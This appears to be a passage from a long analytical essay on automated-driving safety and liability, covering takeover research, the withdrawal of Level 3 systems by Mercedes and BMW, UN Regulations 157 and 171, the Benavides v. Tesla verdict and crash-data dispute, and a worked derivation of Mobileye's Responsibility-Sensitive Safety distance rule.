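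But average takeover times reveal little about the drivers most likely to crash. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in that distribution. Almost all of the 129 studies used simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Someone who has used the system for a year without incident and is halfway through a film may respond differently.

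Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes studies in which drivers who better understood the traffic around them did not reliably steer or brake better, while mental stress made takeovers worse. In a simulator experiment with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that the gap to the car in front did not significantly affect how quickly drivers reacted, but did affect how long they then took to bring the car under control. Checking that drivers are looking at the road therefore cannot establish that they are ready to handle the situation on it.

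A much longer warning might not help either. Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, but get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early demand as a false alarm. The fallback stop reduces the danger when a driver never responds, though a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. The stop doesn't help when a driver takes over in time and then makes a mistake.

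### What the companies withdrew, and why

Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system it sold in the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW followed in February. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, published by electrive, reported that the updated 7 Series would lose Personal Pilot L3, which BMW had introduced in 2024.

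| | Level 3 system | Supervised replacement |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | German motorways, up to 60 km/h; €6,000 | Motorways, up to 130 km/h; approval usable in 60 countries; €1,450 in the iX3, with city functions |
| Mercedes | German motorways, up to 95 km/h; parts of California and Nevada, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Motorways and city streets; China first, then the United States and later Europe |

A BMW spokesperson quoted in heise's *Autonomous Driving* cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company had reassessed the system's value to customers and the US rules, which require state-by-state certification.

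The prices and limits in the table make the companies' explanation believable, though companies have an interest in how they explain a retreat and these reports include no sales figures. BMW was charging four times as much for a system that worked only in slow motorway traffic and needed an expensive laser sensor (lidar). In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only in clear daylight and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

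S&P Global accepts that cost and weak demand mattered, but lists the shift in liability first among the main reasons for the move to Level 2+. It cites no statement from a carmaker to support this. In *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), TechInsights also considers BMW's explanation incomplete, but identifies the handover as the problem, which it thinks BMW "managed rather than solved".

Both carmakers knew about liability when they launched their eyes-off systems, so liability alone cannot explain why they gave them up in 2026. Systems that the driver must supervise, known as Level 2, had also improved by then. UN rules for Level 2 systems took effect in September 2024, six months after BMW's eyes-off system went on sale, and now allow hands-free motorway driving in many countries.

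The likely size of the damages also counts against liability as the main reason. Goodall cites figures that put human drivers at about one fatal crash per 65 million miles. Suppose a car covers 20,000 miles at Level 3 during its life, crashes as often as human drivers do, and costs its maker €5 million per fatal crash. The maker would then expect to pay about €1,500 per car, a quarter of what BMW charged. Fatal crashes should be rarer in slow motorway traffic, but non-fatal injuries, legal fees and large American jury awards would add to the total.

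Liability may still have mattered indirectly. S&P Global suggests that Level 3 systems work only in narrow conditions because the maker is liable for what they do, and narrow conditions reduce demand. Since January 2023, UN rules have allowed speeds up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself during a fallback stop, but BMW kept its limit at 60 km/h. BMW may have feared the liability or found the engineering too expensive, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Cost and limited usefulness therefore remain the best-supported reasons for giving up the systems.

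Other carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Mercedes itself is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

### What each system has to prove before sale

Both kinds of system need tests on a track and on public roads and an audit of the maker's design, but they have to meet very different standards.

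| | Level 2 (Regulation 171) | Level 3 (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Must "aim to" avoid them or make them less severe | Must not cause any that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable |
| Main test of safety | The driver can always step in safely | The car does at least as well as a competent and careful human |
| Traffic rules | The driver makes up for gaps in compliance | The car must comply |
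| System fault | The car ends its assistance in a way the driver can handle | The car demands a takeover and aims to make it safe |
| Driver looks away | Warning within five seconds | Allowed, if the driver seems able to take over |

WardsAuto reports that the new Mercedes system lacks the full set of backups that would keep it working after a failure. To reach Level 3, it would mainly need duplicate steering, braking and power systems. A Level 2 system relies on the driver to take over if something fails.

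In its regulation, UNECE acknowledges that a Level 2 car may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's involvement as making up for this. Yet in the introduction, UNECE warns of automation complacency and says that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind. The performance requirements set no minimum for how often drivers must catch the car's errors, although the system's safety depends on drivers catching them.

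Regulation 171 instead requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away, the car must give a warning within five seconds and a stronger one within another three. It must begin to stop no later than ten seconds after that, so it may travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, after the driver looks away. These warnings would have interrupted Vasquez's 26.5-second look away from the road. They might not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because Vasquez last looked down for about five seconds, and a warning at the legal limit would have come just as Vasquez looked up.

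A supervising driver can also get very little notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Regulation 171 requires makers to allow for the driver's reaction time, but it has no equivalent of the ten-second minimum.

The gap in paperwork may grow under the global rules for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above) that a UN forum adopted in June 2026. Makers will have to present a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

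### Whether liability favours the supervised design

In the C + sH model, a supervised system lowers both the maker's precaution costs (C), because the driver replaces the backup hardware, and the maker's share of the harm (s), because the driver takes much of the blame. Liability rules therefore favour the design that needs less assurance. But BMW probably saved more on precautions than on liability, and it might have made the same choice if s had been equal for both systems.

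Supervised driving could be safer than eyes-off driving if people really did supervise, because an attentive driver and a good machine can each catch the other's mistakes. A Level 3 driver who is reading email catches none. But evidence from Tempe and earlier research suggests that many people will not supervise for long, and the new systems work at higher speeds and on more complicated roads.

China may provide a test of how much liability deters carmakers from Level 3. Its draft law would make carmakers liable at Level 3 but leave liability with the driver at Level 2, so if liability deters carmakers, they should avoid Level 3. So far it has not deterred Volkswagen. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company has started testing in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027. A clear rule may even encourage carmakers, since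 a company can insure against a risk it understands. But a test permit commits Volkswagen to very little, and the law is not yet final.

Legislatures could also make the maker of a Level 2 system pay part of the cost of a crash when the driver predictably stopped watching the road. The maker would then have a reason to improve driver monitoring or to fit the backup systems that Level 3 needs. The driver should remain partly liable, to have a reason to keep watching.

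### What crash data on supervised systems can show

A single crash can expose a particular fault, but it is weak evidence of how risky a driving system is. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla that killed a pedestrian on a California interstate, reportedly while using the company's supervised Full Self-Driving system. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, which the public US crash reports don't include.

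Regulation 171 fills part of this gap. Makers must report crashes that injure someone badly enough to need medical help or that set off the airbags. A crash counts even if the system switched off up to five seconds earlier, so makers cannot exclude crashes in which it switched off just before impact. Makers must also report the distance driven with the system active each year. Regulators can then calculate a crash rate for the driver and the system together, and see whether it changes after a major software update.

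They cannot easily tell whether the system makes driving safer. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and if they do so mostly on motorways in good weather, those safer conditions alone will lower its crash rate. A fair comparison needs similar drivers on similar roads. Comparing the system with Level 3 is even harder, because the few eyes-off cars on sale drove mostly in slow traffic.

Crash rates also don't show how much the driver contributes to safety. In the notation used for the Tempe crash, they measure only f(1 − c), the dangerous errors that drivers miss, and not fc, those they correct in time. With both figures, regulators could work out c. For example, 990 corrected errors and 10 crashes would mean that drivers caught 99 per cent. The yearly reports must list how often the system switched itself off, but not how often the driver had to overrule it. Carmakers could log each time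 a driver brakes or steers against the system and review a sample to see which interventions prevented a crash.

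## Benavides v. Tesla: crash records as safety data and as evidence

After a supervised car crashes, the fullest record of the crash is often a file that only the carmaker can read. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a hacker hired by the victims' lawyers recovered that file five and a half years after the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The dispute over the file may have increased that amount.

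### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Tesla Model S. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that McGee had bought the car to use Autopilot on this 100-mile trip. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

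McGee told the police that he had not been looking. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news article on a later ruling, reports that he admitted an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds of travel at his speed.

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argues that the crash was entirely McGee's fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and had never read its warnings. Tesla also says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

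The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's family, argued that Tesla had made this kind of misuse too easy. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design faults that the judge allowed them to put to the jury. One was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work. Tesla instructed them to keep to divided highways without cross traffic, but the car did not enforce this. The other was that the car checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, which drivers had learned to fake with an orange or a water bottle.

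When a driver ignored repeated warnings, McGee's car recorded a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the night of the crash. Tesla cites them as proof that he ignored its warnings. They are equally good evidence that the lockout did not work on him, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Before anyone was hurt, an engineer could have concluded that the lockout was not working on McGee, because he triggered it about once every four days and could clear it in seconds.

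### Five years without the crash record

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which Electrek (2025) describes as a package of video, data from the car's internal network and data from its event recorder. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

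Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the car's computers and took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla sent Riso a video from the forward camera and a log of McGee's phone call. He closed his investigation more than a year after the crash without seeing the snapshot. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

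The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) includes Tesla's account of its search. When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla looked for the snapshot under the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip. It found no match for either number and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In 2024 it told the court that it had already produced all the data it had.

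That August, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police, who had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' hacker, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and in October he found the snapshot within minutes. He also found the message confirming that Tesla had received it. According to Kushner, Tesla's outside lawyers wrote as late as November that the data the company had received included no snapshot. Tesla later conceded that the file had been on its servers all along.

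The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven. In April 2025 she refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent and had wasted the plaintiffs' time and money, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, in time for their experts to use it. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of the search.

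Some evidence supported the plaintiffs' suspicions. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot team manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the company's copy. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told the jury it would never have hidden a file that helped its case.

Smith's explanation may clear Tesla of bad faith, but it does not reflect well on the company's safety work. If Tesla could not find the fullest record of a fatal crash when it looked, its engineers probably learned little from that record during the years when it was also unavailable as evidence.

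### The verdict and the appeal

The jury deliberated for less than a day. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

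In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports it.

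Tesla argues that the worst error of the trial was letting the jury hear evidence about how it handled the data. Three witnesses testified about nothing else. Judge Bloom ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla replies that losing a file in 2019 cannot make a car defective when it was sold. This is a reasonable point about strict liability, which depends on the condition of the product and not on how its maker behaved afterwards. The plaintiffs argue that a company that believed its car had worked properly would have had no reason to hide the record. That inference requires Tesla to have hidden the record deliberately, which the judge had not found.

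Nobody knows how much the dispute added to the award. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. But she was not on the jury, and the jurors had also heard about earlier Autopilot crashes and the claims Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had made for the system.

The appeal could reduce the award without overturning the finding of fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages. The Chamber and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say the cap should apply only to Tesla's share, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total award to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than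 a one-to-one ratio, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

### Must a carmaker add safeguards that are not standard?

The plaintiffs said the Model S should have had three features: a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Four business groups object in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of these was industry custom in 2019. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was made, and the groups fear that juries will instead judge old cars by the features of new ones. They add that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind.

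They also argue that liability could discourage makers from adding safety features. The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs these features, not that every car does. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by selling the car with no driver assistance, even if Autopilot makes most drivers safer. In the C + sH model, adding a safety feature could lower the total harm, H, but raise the maker's share of it, s, by enough that the maker pays more.

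That risk is real, but the duty is less strange than the groups suggest. A system that steers can create, through automation complacency, some of the inattention that a camera or a geofence is meant to control, so it is reasonable to ask the company selling it to address that danger. Whether Autopilot created McGee's inattention is harder to establish, because people also drop their phones in ordinary cars.

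The claim about industry custom is also weaker for some features than for others. Kushner writes that other carmakers used GPS to keep their systems on divided highways, and that the NTSB had recommended both geofencing and better attention checks to six carmakers in 2017. Five described what they would do, and Tesla did not reply. Tesla answers that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a 2019 car with all three features. Both statements can be true, and a jury could reasonably fault Tesla for leaving out the geofence even if no carmaker's system yet braked for vehicles parked off the road. But the verdict does not show which alleged defects the jury accepted, and Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if the evidence for any one of them was insufficient.

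Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argues more narrowly that they should be ruled out wherever a maker met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less at fault than someone else. The last condition would protect almost every maker of a Level 2 system, because the driver will usually get most of the blame. A company could then know that many drivers misuse its system and still face no punitive damages for doing nothing about it.

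### Who was in control, and why the system failed

Courts first want a crash record to show whether the car or the driver was in control. Engineers also need it to show why the system did what it did. The table sorts the main kinds of data by which of these they show. Its last column lists what UN Regulation 157, the approval rules for Level 3 motorway systems, requires a car's recorder to store.

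| Data | Question | In the Key Largo crash | Required by Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Who was in control? | Autopilot on, cruise control overridden | Yes |
| Warnings and transition demands | Who was in control? | Last alert 1.65 seconds before impact | Transition demands only |
| Driver input | Who was in control? | Foot on the accelerator; braked too late | Yes, if it overrides the system |
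| Images | Why did it fail? | The end of the road, the Tahoe and the couple | No |
| Detections | Why did it fail? | A vehicle at 170 feet, a pedestrian at 116 feet | No |
| Planned path | Why did it fail? | Straight through the Tahoe | No |
| Software version | Why did it fail? | | Yes |

From the first three rows alone, the jury would have seen a simple case of a driver who pressed the accelerator, ignored the road and braked too late. For a Level 2 car, data on who was in control will nearly always count against the driver, because the driver is supposed to be supervising. At Level 3 the same data will often count against the maker, because it can prove that the car was driving and had not yet prompted the driver to take over.

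The plaintiffs based their case against the design on the other rows. The hacker turned the snapshot into a video that showed what the car had detected and its planned path. The car detected a vehicle ahead when it was traveling at 62 mph and was 1.9 seconds from the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data showed the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, 3.8 seconds before impact.

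A car braking at 0.8 g needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. From 170 feet, even immediate full braking would barely have stopped the car in time, and real brakes take a moment to reach full force. From 350 feet, the car could have stopped well short of the Tahoe. A warning at 350 feet would have helped less than automatic braking. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond, the average takeover time in the studies of Level 3 handovers, and then braked at 0.8 g would still have hit the Tahoe at about 37 mph unless he also steered away.

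These figures do not refute Tesla's claim that no 2019 car would have avoided the crash. That claim depends on how the systems of the time were designed to respond to an object off the road and a driver pressing the accelerator, not on how quickly a car can stop. The record showed what the car had detected, but not what a reasonably safe car should have done in response.

Both sides used the same video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims could be true, and the jury's division of fault is consistent with that.

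### Why a carmaker might prefer to know less

A detailed crash record helps engineers find a fault and helps a plaintiff prove it existed. A manufacturer that worries more about liability than about finding faults can record less, delete its records quickly, or keep them in a format that nobody else can read.

A hypothetical example shows when recording crash data stops being worthwhile for the maker. Suppose a fleet has ten serious crashes, each causing $10 million of harm. Full records would prove the maker at fault in four and clear it in the other six. Without records, plaintiffs could prove their case in only two.

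| | Harm | Crashes the maker pays for | Maker's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | $100 million | 2 | $20 million |
| Full records, nothing learned | $100 million | 4 | $40 million |
| Full records, one faulty crash prevented | $90 million | 3 | $30 million |
| Full records, two faulty crashes prevented | $80 million | 2 | $20 million |

Preventing one crash saves society $10 million, but the maker is better off without records if its engineers can use them to prevent only one. The maker breaks even if they prevent two, not counting the cost of the recorders.

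The result depends on what courts do when records are missing. If they blamed the maker in six of the ten unrecorded crashes instead of two, the maker would pay $60 million without records and at most $40 million with them. A maker that is often blamed unfairly therefore has reason to want a good recorder. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot in a crash into a Texas house that killed a woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without pedal data, Tesla might have struggled to rebut a claim that the car had accelerated by itself.

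It suits a manufacturer best to record everything and control who sees it, because its engineers can then learn from every crash and its lawyers can produce the records that help. Tesla's system came close to this. Kushner describes a proprietary format that only Tesla could decode, which left investigators dependent on the company's cooperation. Benavides therefore illustrates the danger of leaving the only readable copy of crash data with a company that may be at fault. It is poor evidence that liability makes companies record less, since Tesla recorded a great deal.

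That control may be getting tighter. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has restricted access to crash data so much that he could not recover it from a similar crash today. A carmaker has good reasons to lock its computers, such as keeping out thieves and protecting customers' privacy. But these restrictions keep out a victim's expert too, unless someone can compel the company to grant access.

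### How far the rules of evidence help

Under American law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a carmaker can reasonably expect one after a fatal crash. If it destroys the evidence, a court may tell the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, which is called an adverse inference.

This remedy is narrow. For electronic records in federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an adverse inference only if the lost record cannot be restored or replaced and the company intended to deprive the other side of it, so carelessness is not enough. The duty to preserve records also covers only records that exist. A company that designs its cars to store very little, or to overwrite data before anyone expects a lawsuit, usually does not violate that duty.

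In Benavides, the formal penalty for negligence was paying the plaintiffs' costs, which were small compared with the $243 million judgment. The informal penalty may have been much larger, if the jury punished Tesla for conduct that the judge had found to be merely careless. Neither penalty is a good incentive, because the first is too weak to make a company improve its archives and the second depends on how angry the jury is.

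Both penalties also depend on someone discovering that the record exists. The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the computers for five years. After a serious crash, insurers often write the car off, and it may be scrapped. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson therefore advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to put the car on hold until they know what happened. If McGee's car had been scrapped, Tesla's mistaken statement that it had no snapshot would probably have gone uncorrected.

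Courts can be harsher when they find intent. In October 2025, a Florida state judge in a separate wrongful-death case found that Tesla had "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" disobeyed two orders to hand over documents about vehicle tests, Electrek reported. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla eventually produced them in a format that made them "virtually useless" to the plaintiffs. Test results raise the same problem as crash records because they are useful both to a company's engineers and to the people suing it.

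### What recorder rules would have preserved

A recording requirement takes away the maker's choice of whether to record. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to log each time the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, or begins an emergency manoeuvre or a fallback stop. It must also log severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. The recorder may overwrite its oldest entries when full. The data must survive a serious crash, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard connection. National law determines who may access it.

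With standard access, Riso could have read the log without a Tesla technician. But he would have found only data that establishes who was in control. He would have learned that the system was on and that the driver had overridden part of it, and nothing about what the car had detected. The times are also accurate only to about a second, which is coarse for a crash in which the last alert came 1.65 seconds before impact. A recorder like this helps more with assigning blame than with improving safety, and it leaves the manufacturer in control of the most useful engineering data.

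Negotiations on the global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, included a proposal to store images from 7 seconds before a trigger, such as a collision, to 7 seconds after it. Earlier crashes show how much that window would capture. At Key Largo, 7 seconds at 62 mph is about 640 feet. That covers every detection the two sides argued about, but not the first 4 of the 11 seconds in which McGee could have seen the junction. In Tempe, the Uber car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so the window would have covered everything from detection to impact. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Kushner recounts, a Tesla on Autopilot drove on for about 40 seconds after a collision killed its driver, Jeremy Banner, so the window would have missed most of what followed the collision.

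Images alone would still not explain the system's mistakes. Video from the Tempe crash could show that Herzberg was visible, but the NTSB used the software's changing classifications and predicted paths to work out why the car failed. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct such outputs by running the saved images through the same version of the software, which is a good reason to record the version. The reconstruction will be incomplete if the car also relied on radar or lidar and the recorder did not keep that data.

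These requirements apply only to Level 3 and above, so they would not have covered McGee's car anyway. That threshold is awkward because millions of drivers use supervised systems, and these are the cars for which it is hardest to tell whether the driver or the design was at fault.

Extending the rules to Level 2 would require little new technology. Tesla's car assembled the whole snapshot and sent it to the company within about three minutes. A regulator could require the maker to keep that package for a fixed period after any crash that sets off the airbags, and to give crash investigators a readable copy. Storage would add little to the maker's precaution costs, C. The larger expense would come from s, because plaintiffs could prove faults that now go unproved, so carmakers will probably resist the requirement. Privacy is a better objection, since the images also record passers-by, but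 a rule could address much of it by limiting who may see the images and for how long.

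## Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a driving rule that defines fault

A crash record can show what an automated car detected and did, but judging the car also requires a standard for how it should have driven. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras and chips, has written such a standard, a set of equations called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The equations specify when a car is too close to another road user and what it must then do. They also define fault, because a car that has obeyed them is by definition not responsible for a crash. Mobileye is therefore trying to use one set of rules for both safety assurance and blame allocation.

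### Why Mobileye rejected proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that no company can drive far enough to prove its car safe. They put the risk of a death in ordinary driving at one in a million per hour. They assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. They take this figure from airbags and aviation and compare it to the chance of a wing falling off an aircraft in flight. A billion hours of driving is about 30 billion miles.

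Their lemma shows that even this distance would settle little. Suppose a car has an accident with probability p in any hour, and a tester watches it for 1/p hours. The chance of seeing no accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p)

which the paper proves is at least e to the power of minus 2, or 13.5 per cent, whenever p is below 0.1. For very small p it is close to 37 per cent. So a car that has one accident every 100 million hours, ten times the target rate, has better than a one-in-three chance of a clean record after 100 million hours. The tester could not tell it from a car that never crashes.

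The lemma is correct, but it weakens the case for mileage testing less than the paper suggests. Driving 4.6 times as far cuts the chance of a misleading clean record to 1 per cent, which is the calculation behind Goodall's figure of 300 million miles for fatal crashes. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in under three years. To demonstrate one death per billion hours with the same confidence, the fleet would need to drive about 138 billion miles, which would take more than 1,200 years. Mileage testing can therefore show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do, but not that it is a thousand times safer. The paper's only evidence that society will insist on a thousandfold improvement is an analogy with aircraft and airbags.

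Software updates are a bigger problem for mileage testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a change to one line of code as creating a new system, whose safety record starts from zero. Old recordings don't help much, because they show how other drivers reacted to the old software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also think that validating a simulator would be harder than building a safe car, because the simulator would have to imitate human drivers, including reckless ones. Most updates are surely too small to make all earlier evidence worthless. But the 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on a subsystem's old record after the subsystem has changed, and three years is a long wait between versions even if the target is only to match human drivers.

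### A car that never causes an accident

No car can guarantee that it will never crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid that situation is to stay in the garage. Mobileye's substitute is a proof that the car will never be responsible for a crash. The proof rests on five rules, which in everyday words are:

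1. Keep a safe distance from the car ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving into another lane.
3. Give way to someone who wrongly takes your right of way.
4. Take care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The third rule means that a green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.

Engineers have to translate these rules into mathematics separately for each kind of road scene. Each translation pairs a condition the car can check from current positions and speeds with a "proper response", usually braking, that the car must begin when the condition fails.

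The proof works by induction. The car starts in a safe state, meaning one from which its emergency response would avoid any crash that would be its fault. At each moment, its planning software may choose any action that leaves it in another safe state, even if other road users do the worst that the model treats as reasonable. If no such action exists, the car begins the emergency response, which will work because the previous state was safe. The car therefore only has to check one step ahead, many times a second, without predicting the next ten minutes of traffic. The proof holds however the software picks its actions, so a company can use a machine-learning system that nobody fully understands and use the rules to block its dangerous choices.

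This guarantee covers the car's decisions but not its sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still need data to measure sensing errors, but they expect about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to be enough if the car combines several sensor systems. That estimate depends on the systems failing independently. If two systems each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same danger about once in 10 billion hours. But fog or heavy rain can impair several kinds of sensor at once.

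### How far behind the next car

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives a clear derivation of the first rule. A car travelling at speed v follows another travelling at speed w. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at up to B, which is greater than b. The derivation ignores the cars' lengths and takes the worst case throughout:

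1. While it is reacting, the rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b and travels another (v + aρ)²/(2b) before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at B and travels w²/(2B) before it stops.
4. Because B is greater than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. If the cars are apart at both of those moments, they never touch.

The minimum safe distance is what the rear car travels minus what the front car travels:

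d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

The zero covers cases where the front car is pulling away so fast that any gap will do.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres while reacting and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car travels 25 metres while braking. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule.

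The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, each row changes one value and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Values above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |

Hasuo's example values include a response time of 0.3 seconds, which a computer could plausibly achieve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. That is wise, because whoever sets them decides both how much room cars leave and who is at fault in a crash.

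The formula also works for something that is not moving along the road if w is set to zero. A car with the original values needs about 260 feet to stop from 44 mph, the speed of Uber's test car in Tempe. Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg from about 350 feet. A planner that followed Mobileye's rules could have stopped the car in time, but only if the rest of the software had recognised that she was crossing the road.

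### When the front car brakes harder than the model allows

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 56.5 metres behind, and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car then stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car needs 81.5 metres to react and stop, but has only 56.5 + 20 = 76.5. That is 5 metres too few, so the rear car hits the front car at √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 metres per second (14 mph).

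Under the distance rule alone, the rear car is not responsible, because it kept the gap and braked as hard as the rule required. The model defines braking harder than B as unreasonable, so it assigns fault to the front car, even if that car's driver was braking to avoid a child.

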